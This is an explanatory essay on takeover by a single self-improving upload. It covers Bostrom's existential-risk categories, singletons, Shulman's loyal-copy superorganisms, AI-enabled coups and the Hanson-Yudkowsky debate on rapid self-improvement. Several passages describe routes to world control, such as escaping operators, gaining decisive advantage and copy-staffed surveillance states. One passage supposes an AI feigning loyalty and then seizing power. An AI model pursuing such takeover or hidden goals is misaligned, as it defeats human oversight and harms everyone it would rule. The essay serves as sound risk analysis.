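# Takeover by a single self-interested enhanced mind, and what the long-run future would lose

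## What a shriek is, and the scenario of the self-improving upload

Takeover by a transcending upload is a scenario from the study of existential risks, which are events that could end or permanently cripple the future of intelligent life from Earth. One human mind, running on a computer, makes itself far more intelligent than anyone else, takes control of the world and shapes all later history to its own selfish wishes. Humanity need not go extinct, but civilisation achieves very little of the good it could have, despite technology far beyond today's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called such outcomes *shrieks* and listed this one first.

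His two-paragraph description is conditional at nearly every step. It begins by supposing that people learn to upload minds before they build AI as capable as a human. An upload is a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer, which reproduces the computations that the brain's neurons carried out. If the transfer succeeds, the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness survive it, so the upload is a particular person, with that person's character.

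An uploaded mind is much easier to improve than a biological one. Engineers could run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its architecture. Bostrom suggests that past a certain point the improved upload could work out how to make itself smarter, and each new version would be better than the last at designing its successor. If this process is sudden, one upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays at a roughly human level. That gap may well give the upload great power, for instance through the rapid invention of new technologies, and it might be able to stop other people from uploading if it wanted to. The resulting world may reflect the preferences of one egoist, and Bostrom adds that in the worst case such a world would be worse than worthless.

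Bostrom does not argue for two of these steps. He describes what might follow if the improvement were sudden, but does not try to show that it would be. He also does not try to show that the person who got so far ahead would be selfish. An upload could shut out rivals without being selfish. It might bar others from uploading because it feared what a worse person would do with the same power, and then govern generously, in which case its takeover need not be a shriek.

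### Existential risk and its four classes

Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk either destroys those it affects or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

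The second half of that definition can cover a takeover, but only if the harm is permanent. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but still endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same test, an upload that seized the world and lost it a century later would have caused an enormous disaster but not an existential one, provided that what came afterwards could still go well.

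He divides existential risks into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper:

- *Bangs.* Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose. Someone might release self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which then eat the biosphere.
- *Crunches.* Human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. By a posthuman society Bostrom means one of technologically enhanced beings, with far greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives. A fundamentalist movement might come to rule the world and use surveillance or mind control to hold technology still for good.
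- *Shrieks.* Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". The selfish upload's world is an example.
- *Whimpers.* A posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, slowly and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only in traces. Competition might bring this about, if agents who spend some of their resources on play lose ground to agents who spend everything on growth.

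A shriek differs from a crunch in that something posthuman comes to exist. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He counts this as a shriek unless the machine is too limited to qualify as a form of posthumanity itself. By the same reasoning, the outcome would be a shriek even if the upload kept every other person exactly as people are now, because the upload itself would be posthuman.

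### Why a shriek needs a judgement of value

Identifying a shriek requires a moral judgment because the definition includes the word "desirable", whereas an observer with no moral opinions could identify a bang by checking whether anyone was left. Bostrom concedes that until we know what is desirable, we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks. He answers that some scenarios would count as shrieks on most reasonable interpretations of "desirable", and he offers the upload as one of them.

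Whether a future counts as a shriek depends on one's values, as an example from Bostrom shows. If a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that the people alive today get to take part in it, then a smooth and peaceful transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the wide use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), because almost everyone now living would have died first. Bostrom leaves open whether to accept the premise. The verdict on the upload scenario depends less on values, but it can still vary. If the ruler filled the galaxies with blissful copies of itself, someone who cares about variety or about the people it displaced would think the future had been ruined, while someone who counts only total happiness might think it a fairly good result.

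Values also matter for extinction, but only when one asks how bad it would be. Bostrom notes that his account of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves reviews the reasons people give for disputing that early extinction would be bad. Some hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, which makes it unclear what is wrong with the absence of people who never exist. Others think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or that the harm humans do to other species outweighs the value of human lives. Greaves points out that people who doubt that extinction would be a great catastrophe are still likely to regard some other outcomes as catastrophes, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology. So although a shriek is harder to define than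 extinction, people may agree more easily that a particular takeover would be terrible than that extinction would be.

### Three shrieks side by side

Bostrom names three shrieks, plus a catch-all category for unforeseen ones. In each of the three, a single power shapes the posthuman world. They differ in what that power is and what is wrong with its aims.

| Scenario | Whose preferences shape the future | What is wrong with them |
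|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a transcending upload | One enhanced human mind | They are selfish |
| Flawed superintelligence | An AI | Its programmers gave it faulty goals by mistake |
| Repressive global regime | A stable, intolerant world government | They may rest on mistaken religious or ethical convictions |
| The same regime, formed through AI | A few people who control the first superintelligence | They are idiosyncratic, and may or may not be bad |

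The upload knows what it wants and gets it, but everyone else loses out, and whatever else might have existed is lost. The flawed superintelligence gives nobody what they wanted, because its goals are a mistake. The same sort of mistake appears among the bangs, where an AI given a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The members of the intolerant government may sincerely believe that they are serving God or morality, while they allow only a small part of the good things that a posthuman world could contain.

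The table's last row is a variant that Bostrom describes briefly, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and can choose its goals. If the machine arises suddenly and is strong enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only the values of its owners or designers, and whether that is a shriek depends on those values. If the group is a single selfish person, the case differs from the upload scenario mainly in where the superhuman intelligence is located. The upload scenario also assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, whereas this variant does not require uploads at all.

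Bostrom writes that the shriek scenarios as a group "appear to have substantial probability" and that planners should therefore take them seriously. He gives no probability for the upload scenario, and the rest of the paper doesn't provide enough information to work one out. He subjectively thinks it would be a mistake to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he doesn't divide that total among the four classes, except to say that crunches seem much less likely than bangs. He also says that he tried to order the scenarios within each class by rough probability. The upload comes first among the shrieks, so in 2002 he thought it somewhat more likely than the flawed superintelligence or the repressive regime. He says he means the ordering of the bangs more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion, and there is little reason to treat the ordering of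 the shrieks as any firmer.

### The new classification of 2013

Eleven years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four names with four new classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The classes differ in whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature come close to the maximum feasible. Under extinction and stagnation, humanity never reaches it. Under subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects but later loses them. Under flawed realisation, humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the value that was otherwise attainable can come about, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later.

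The selfish upload's world fits this third class. Within it, Bostrom distinguishes ephemeral realisation, where a civilisation uses its mature technology well and then degenerates, from unconsummated realisation, where it never puts the technology to good use. By these definitions, the upload's world is an unconsummated realisation, though Bostrom's own example is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

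A superintelligent upload that froze technology at some lower level for fear of rivals would normally still count as technologically mature, so the outcome would usually not be permanent stagnation, even if it looked like it. In a footnote to his 2013 paper, Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature if it could quickly develop the relevant technologies should it decide to, whether or not it ever uses them. He applies this to superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent what they lack, and a superintelligent upload could normally do the same.

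When Bostrom renamed the categories, he also made clearer which of them depend on values. He says that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are normative classes. He compares existential risk to democracy. Anyone can tell, without consulting their political ideals, that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but people can't settle some other cases without taking a position on what a democracy ought to be.

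His argument about time matters more for the upload. Because nothing travels faster than light, a newly mature civilisation starts with the resources of about one planet and would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of what it could eventually obtain. Most of the value at stake therefore lies very far in the future, and a delay of several million years is "brief" by this measure. A selfish ruler who wasted the first million years and then handed everything to wiser successors would not have produced a flawed realisation.

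People living through a takeover could not be sure whether it would last. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship set up with the help of AI. Shortly afterwards, observers might think it almost certain to last forever, but there would still be some chance that it was short-lived. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, they could not yet know that one had happened. They could still have had good reason to prevent the dictatorship, because risk depends on what is likely at the time of acting.

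### One ruler, one order, or many powers

A shriek is a kind of outcome, and the central term for describing who holds power in it, "singleton", is also Bostrom's. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency's powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Unified rule on Earth would not be enough if independent space colonies lay within reach.

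He lists a transcending upload that achieves world domination as one example of a singleton, along with a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic. A moral code that everyone follows and enforces can also be a singleton, if it coordinates behaviour across the whole world. A singleton may include an enormous variety of people who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve problems of global coordination, but they can be good or bad.

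So the word "singleton" is too broad to describe the upload scenario on its own. A *sole ruler* is the one agent, whether an upload, a person or an AI, whose preferences decide how the future goes after a takeover. A sole ruler with a secure hold on the world heads a singleton, but a democratic world republic is a singleton without a sole ruler. In a *plural outcome*, several independent agents or groups keep real power, with no single agency at the top. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. His claim covers every kind of singleton, including democratic ones, so it is not a forecast that the upload will win.

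Two questions remain in dispute. The first is whether a single agent would come to dominate, or whether others would keep up well enough for power to stay shared. Bostrom's scenario assumes a sudden leap by one upload, and people who expect improvement to be gradual or to spread quickly have no reason to accept that assumption. The second is how much would be lost if one selfish agent did win, which depends on what that agent would want and what would have happened otherwise. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton is worse than a bad state because "all the eggs are in one basket" and no healthier neighbour remains to compete with it or take in its refugees. Yet he also expects a world without any singleton to be prone to arms races and a wasteful scramble for space, and in 2013 he allowed that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Someone may therefore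 accept that a selfish ruler would waste most of the future and still doubt that many rival powers would have wasted less.

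## The view that one self-improving mind would take over

The case for a single winner starts from the fact that people can copy a program, pause it, save it, change it and move it to a faster machine. Nobody has ever been able to do these things to a human mind, but an upload that controlled the computer it ran on could do all of them to itself. On this view, even an ordinary capable person with these powers could gain a lead over everyone who lacked them, and then use that lead to stop anyone else from acquiring them.

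The condition about controlling the computer matters because a new upload begins as a file on somebody's computer, and whoever operates that computer can pause, copy or delete the upload. Before an upload could take over the world, it would have to own its hardware, win over the people who ran it or escape from them. Bostrom does not discuss this stage.

### Speed, copies and saved states

With enough hardware, a computer that reproduces a brain's computations could run them faster than the brain does, so an upload could live through months while everyone else lived through a day. Uploads could also be copied. It takes decades to raise and train an engineer, but an upload who is already an engineer can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a file, and both versions have all the original's skills.

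Take a mind that runs at 100 times human speed, in 1,000 copies, for one year:

100 × 1,000 × 1 year = 100,000 person-years of thinking

If anything, the total is too low, because people sleep and take holidays. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so an upload that needed no rest would do more than four years of full-time work in each person-year.

Speed and copies are not interchangeable, though. Each copy lives through only one century during the year, so a project in which every step depends on the one before gets a hundred years of work, however many copies are running. Copies help with work that can be divided, but they start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so a thousand copies of one physicist will tend to miss the same things. Physical processes also don't speed up with the upload. It would experience a one-day experiment as a hundred days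 of waiting, and the two years needed to build a factory as two centuries. And 100,000 person-years is small next to the output of the world's researchers, who number in the millions. If the upload outstripped them, it would be because it had done a century of consecutive thinking in one year, with every copy working toward the same goal.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an upload could get more work out of the same hardware. People's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An upload could save its state at regular intervals and find the saved state in which it worked best. For each short task, it would start a copy from that state and delete the copy afterward to free the computer for the next task. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the task required, and new copies would start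 from that better-informed state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so, though it would require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies.

That gain comes only once, but experiments on copies could produce gains that build on each other. An experimenter could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. The experimenter could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but some might make it more productive. The experimenter could restore a saved copy after a failed change, which a surgeon operating on a living brain can't do, and so could try many changes even if most of them failed.

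This makes Bostrom's feedback loop easier to believe in one respect. Trial and selection require much less understanding of how brains produce intelligence than an upload would seem to need to redesign itself. Farmers, for example, bred better livestock long before anyone understood genes. But Shulman claims only that some alterations might raise productivity. It doesn't follow that the gains would continue to a superhuman level, since the human brain might allow only a few easy improvements. He also points out that some methods might work only on the mind the experimenter had studied. The more often that was true, the more of the advantage would stay with copies of that mind.

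### Copies that share one purpose

Shulman's main argument is that copies of one upload could cooperate far more closely than people do. This matters because even a thousand fast minds would pose little threat to the world's governments if they kept quarrelling with each other. He calls a group of related uploads a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker ants do for a colony.

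All copies of a saved upload begin with the same motives and loyalties. An organiser could check these through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, then make as many copies of the tested version as the work required. Copies that ran for a long time might diverge as their experiences differed, so members of a superorganism would agree to deletion after a limited period, and fresh copies of the tested version would replace them.

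Shulman draws partly on the philosophy of personal identity to explain why anyone would agree to that. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection with some future person, whether or not that person is strictly oneself. An upload that held such a view might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the traveller dies. Other uploads might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death for her country.

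A selfish upload has a harder problem, because a thousand copies of an egoist would seem to be a thousand egoists, each wanting the gains for herself. Shulman has a partial answer. Suppose that A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two people, B and C. Because she cares about both equally, she does best if B and C also care equally about each other, so she has a reason to train or alter them until they do. B and C would then no longer be egoists in the ordinary sense, though together they could still be entirely selfish towards everyone else. The takeover scenario therefore needs an egoist who regards all her copies as herself, or who can produce copies that regard one another that way. If she got this step wrong, she would face rivals who had all her abilities and knew her plans.

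Shulman expects market competition to favour superorganisms. If uploads can do nearly every job, people will copy them until an upload's wage barely covers the cost of its hardware. At that point even a modest productivity advantage lets one line of copies outbid the others for hardware, and self-concerned uploads who live on their wages can no longer pay for the hardware they need to exist. A superorganism would also find it easier to profit from its discoveries. An ordinary company that sold improved uploads would have to rely on the courts to stop customers from copying them, whereas members of a superorganism could agree not to multiply beyond the most profitable number.

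Several superorganisms could also grow from different founders. Shulman describes how two mistrustful states, each run by copies of a different upload, could enforce a treaty. They would send out joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, and would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that the inspectors couldn't use what they had learned to plan an attack. On a larger scale, the same method could unite many superorganisms in a singleton with no sole ruler. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make any singleton easier to form. That raises the risk of one with objectionable values, but lowers the risk of unrestrained competition.

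In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. In his account, the main argument is that someone will soon design an architecture that lets an artificial mind grow quickly from very stupid to extremely clever. Shulman's argument does seem auxiliary, because loyal copies would help a leader use and keep a lead but don't explain how one mind would get so far ahead.

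### From a lead to control of the world

The upload would need what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. Being ahead of the next-strongest rival is not enough, because the weaker powers could unite. A holder of this advantage might still decide not to take control.

The upload's most direct way to such a lead is technology. Bostrom suggests that it might perfect designs for nanotechnology, which means machines built with atomic precision. To build them, the upload would need laboratories, factories and either robots or people to work in them. It could pay for these by selling its copies' labour. Shulman refers to economic models in which an economy of uploads doubles every few weeks or less. If one country's economy doubled every four weeks while the rest of the world's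 did not grow, it would be about 90 times as large after six months and about 8,000 times as large after a year. Growth like that requires power stations and factories to multiply nearly as fast as software, which is much harder to believe than software alone multiplying at that rate.

Wealth and better machines give control only if they let the leader stop everyone else. Shulman writes that a large enough economic or technological lead could let one power disarm the others. Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, since a losing country can still do ruinous damage to the winner. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. If those inhabitants were self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would find the loss no worse than the deletion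 and replacement its members go through every day, as long as it could soon build new hardware with the spoils of war.

The thought experiment shows why fear of retaliation might not restrain such an attacker. But it depends heavily on the attacker's ability to rebuild, because the weapons that kill people also destroy computers, power stations and the factories that make them. A superorganism would also have no special advantage over another superorganism, since neither would be easy to deter.

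Saved copies would matter most after an upload had defeated its opponents, when it would still need staff to govern. Shulman suggests that a superorganism could copy its members billions of times to fill a like-minded army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. Replacing these copies regularly would keep their views from drifting. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution just as well as an appalling and permanent tyranny.

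This whole sequence takes time, and at every stage the argument assumes that no rival acquires comparable uploads before the leader can prevent it.

### Whether uploads would come first

On the evidence of 2025 and 2026, uploads probably won't arrive before human-level AI, as Bostrom's scenario needs them to.

The fullest recent survey of the field is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). They distinguish a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or say that it didn't remember it. An upload in Bostrom's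 sense must be an emulation and must also preserve the original person's values and consciousness, which the survey does not cover.

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring. Scientists make such a map after death by fixing the brain with chemicals, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing each one. With these methods, anyone who hoped to rule the world as an upload would first have to give up the original brain. The largest complete maps so far are of insects. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), gives the total as 166,691 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the fly map the largest brain map to date.

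A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show the connections between neurons is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 neurons. The largest piece of mouse brain imaged this way is also a cubic millimetre and holds about 120,000 neurons. Current projects aim for ten times that volume, or 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain.

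Wiring alone doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to the others, so researchers also need recordings of living brains. No team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains at that level to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from worms, flies and fish how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply those rules to larger brains. They also report that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation must include.

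Simulations are much larger than maps because a programmer can guess the missing wiring. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of the survey's co-authors, describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of its real number of connections. Even so, the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. To match the worked example above, this simplified model would have to run 12,000 times faster, and running 1,000 copies at that speed would take 12 million times as much computing power. In late 2025, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reported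 a more biologically detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections.

The best results come from small brains with complete maps. Schons describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, that used the wiring of a fruit fly's 140,000 brain neurons. When the researchers fed sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from living flies reasonably well. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars.

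Human emulation is much further off. Schons thinks it likely within "the next few decades", though not in the next few years, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. He was once more sceptical. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking it alone would cost billions of dollars. He now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million, using better microscopy, coloured protein labels that distinguish neurons, and AI that traces them. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported that scientists planned to collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain, but that there were doubts about whether this would be feasible or useful. If the model only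 learned to predict the recordings, it would be a simulation rather than an upload.

AI is far ahead of all of this. It doesn't require a map of any brain, and brain mapping now depends on it. As a small example, Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendices to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, as its author explains in the original version. The author argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. The author thinks they would matter mainly if they could greatly reduce the dangers of AI and if a worldwide moratorium on AI gave them time to mature, and considers both unlikely.

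"Ever" is a strong claim to make about a technology that doesn't exist. It is easier to judge whether uploads or human-level AI will come first. Uploads could come first if governments halted AI for decades, or if human-level AI turned out to be much harder than recent progress suggests. Otherwise, equally capable AI will probably exist before the first human upload does, and quite possibly will have helped to make it.

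### One person with obedient AI

If AI comes first, a person could become sole ruler without being uploaded, as in Bostrom's variant where a small group controls the first superintelligence. In the present-day version, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power.

The argument for this view depends on the fact that rulers have always needed other people. A dictator needs soldiers to fight his enemies, officials to carry out his decrees and collect taxes, and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. Soldiers sometimes join the crowd they were ordered to shoot, officials delay and leak, and a general strike can bring down a government. Even when nobody refuses, a ruler who fears refusal has to bargain and share some of the proceeds. Someone still trying to seize power is in a weaker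 position, because he must recruit accomplices and any one of them may talk.

If AI could do these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's consent. It could plan operations, watch for dissent and run the administration, and with enough robots it could also fight and work in factories. The ruler would also have less reason to look after the population, since his wealth would no longer come from its labour. Even a partial change would be dangerous, because a ruler who once needed a hundred thousand willing soldiers might need only a few hundred technicians, who would be much easier to find, pay and watch.

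Whether someone could use capable AI to seize power depends on whom the AI obeys. If military AI followed the law and refused unlawful orders, as human soldiers can, a usurper would be no better off with it than with human soldiers. The danger comes from systems that put one person's commands above the law and the office that person holds.

Shulman's argument about copies also applies to this case. Shulman (2010), *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk given that January, extended it to intelligent software in general. Copies of one AI model start with the same dispositions, so a ruler could test the model's loyalty and then use it to fill every post. Unlike the selfish upload, the ruler wouldn't have to persuade the copies to accept deletion, unless the AI had been made to care about its own survival. The ruler would also risk a hidden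 flaw in one copy being present in all of them.

The argument better explains how one person could hold a country without popular support than how he could take over the world. Other governments and companies might have their own obedient AI, and he would still need a decisive strategic advantage over them. He would also still be a person of ordinary intelligence, dependent on AI for advice he might be unable to check.

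A usurper who depends on AI could lose power to it. A commenter in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI to carry it out, and can't easily use people to keep the AI under control. If the AI had goals of its own and only appeared to be loyal, the coup would make it very easy for the AI to seize power for itself. The usurper would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have resisted him, leaving nobody able to resist the AI.

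## The view that power would stay shared

An upload that can copy itself and think quickly has an enormous advantage over biological people, but not over other uploads. People who expect power to stay shared think that by the time any one mind could take over the world, many others would have similar abilities. Robin Hanson has defended a version of this view since 1994.

### A crowded market of uploads

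Like Bostrom's scenario, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) begins with people learning to upload brains before they can design human-level AI. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Bostrom's upload goes on to redesign itself, but Hanson assumes that nobody would understand the brain well enough to change it much, so uploads would keep ordinary human abilities and motives. On that assumption, the feedback loop never starts, and cheap copying of uploads transforms the world instead.

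In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, and she agrees because she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can also borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. The lawyer has the same reason to agree to more copies, until wages fall to the lowest income she thinks a copy could live on happily. Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones would be enough to drive down the wages of every contract lawyer, biological or not.

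This market would have many workers but would not be equal. A large share of all contract lawyers, for example, would be copies of one woman. If uploading someone cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if computers were so cheap that even the earliest uploads ran very fast, Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. This outcome would be plural only in a very narrow sense, but it would still differ from rule by one upload because the copies would compete for work and owe money to investors. Those investors could include ordinary people, who might grow richer from their shares even as their wages fell.

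All this requires that uploads don't act together. Hanson says in a footnote that there must be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages high. He expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. On takeover by force, he asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. Two reasons are that blond people might be killed next week and that some of the short people's best friends are tall. Revolts are more common among groups that live apart, such as slaves and ethnic minorities under foreign rule. He therefore wants uploads to live among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions.

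The comparison with short people is reasonable for uploads as a class, who would quarrel with each other as much as people do. It is much weaker for a million copies of one person. Unlike short people, the members of one of Shulman's superorganisms would have a common purpose and a way to check each other's loyalty.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) turned the argument into a detailed picture of a society of emulations, or "ems". Ems belong to clans of copies, the economy doubles about every month, and biological humans are retired and live on their investments. In a talk about the book, Hanson said that AI researchers with twenty years' experience typically told him their field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in that time. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total, leaving plenty of time for uploads to arrive first. AI has since advanced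 much faster than that forecast implied, so competing uploads now look like an unlikely route to shared power. But Hanson's arguments about how innovation works don't depend on uploads.

### Whether a leader could pull away from everyone else

He set out those arguments in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. As Haggstrom (2013) explains, Hanson mostly expected uploads to transform the economy, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to an AI that might improve itself enough to take over the world within weeks or even hours. They therefore disagreed partly about which technology would come first.

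Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

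Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but gives a different explanation. Engelbart's computers helped people type and edit, while the hard part of the work still happened in brains he couldn't improve. His team also relied on the rest of the world for nearly all its technical progress. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses and becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5 per cent. If it produced 90 per cent itself, the same improvement would speed up its progress by 45 per cent.

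This is a good reply to the Engelbart example, because a company with thousands of uploaded or artificial engineers might not need everyone else's engineers, while one with better word processors still would. But it doesn't refute Hanson's point about small insights, since a leader that worked in secret would have to find nearly all of them itself.

Secrets also leak, which lets rivals copy whatever works, and shared standards make copying easier. Hanson lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and leaks are among those that narrow the gap. He thinks leaks are the main reason the gains from farming and industry spread more widely than those from the earliest evolution of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all the others.

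Yudkowsky accepts these factors and adds some of his own. Competitors with very different designs can learn less from each other, and he thought different AI projects had little in common. He also thinks a short delay could matter a lot if minds ran fast enough. Suppose that several countries have uploads running at 10,000 times human speed, and one country discovers an improvement 50 minutes before the others. Its uploads would experience those 50 minutes as almost a year in which only they had the improvement.

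His more extreme example gives one team a one-day lead. In the first hour, its uploads do about a year's work and raise their speed to 100,000 times that of a human. In the second, they do more than ten years' work and raise it to a million times. In the third, they would do more than a century's work, so a leak that took a week to reach the rivals would not help them.

That example assumes that molecular-scale factories have already produced plenty of computers far more powerful than today's. Yudkowsky says that if the first accurate uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, about the speed of Fudan University's simplified brain simulation, they would give their owners no special advantage. Hanson expects a fairly smooth transition if scanning and modelling are ready well before computers are cheap. But he concedes that if one group made the last breakthrough when running an upload already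 cost far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth, and might turn it into overwhelming military power. Both men therefore think a takeover is most dangerous when hardware is already cheap and only one idea is missing, and the same would apply to AI.

A leader also needs other people's factories and electricity. Hanson (1999) argues in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists underestimate how much everyone depends on a worldwide division of labour. He points out that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet there is little interest in either. Small groups become more capable over time even in isolation, but those that trade stay far ahead. An upload that cut itself off from the economy would have to make its own chips, power stations and spare parts, and do it better than the rest of the world combined.

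Yudkowsky answers that some technologies could let one group handle every stage of production itself. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 couldn't have conquered the world with it, because nobody could have built more of them. A machine that could copy itself, generate its own power and build weapons from a library of designs would remove that obstacle. Hanson replies that automation doesn't have to make production local, since each group might automate one stage and ship its products to the others. Yudkowsky expects self-copying factories to arrive gradually, with rivals close behind. In an earlier mailing-list exchange about Hanson's essay, Yudkowsky (1999) thought that a sudden takeover would probably require at least a small country or a major corporation, unless AI could already do much of the design work.

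His better argument, about uploads, is that a leader might not need to build much before it won. He guesses that a cubic metre of his imagined computers and a megawatt of electricity could run more uploads than a rival team had human researchers. The leader could buy these in the ordinary way and keep trading until it no longer needed to. Its suppliers would protect everyone else only if they found out in time and were willing to stop selling. Humans might not be among the suppliers, either. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a discussion of Hanson's essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a fast AI would find it easier to copy itself than to bring humans up to speed, and that interdependence does us no good if we aren't part of it.

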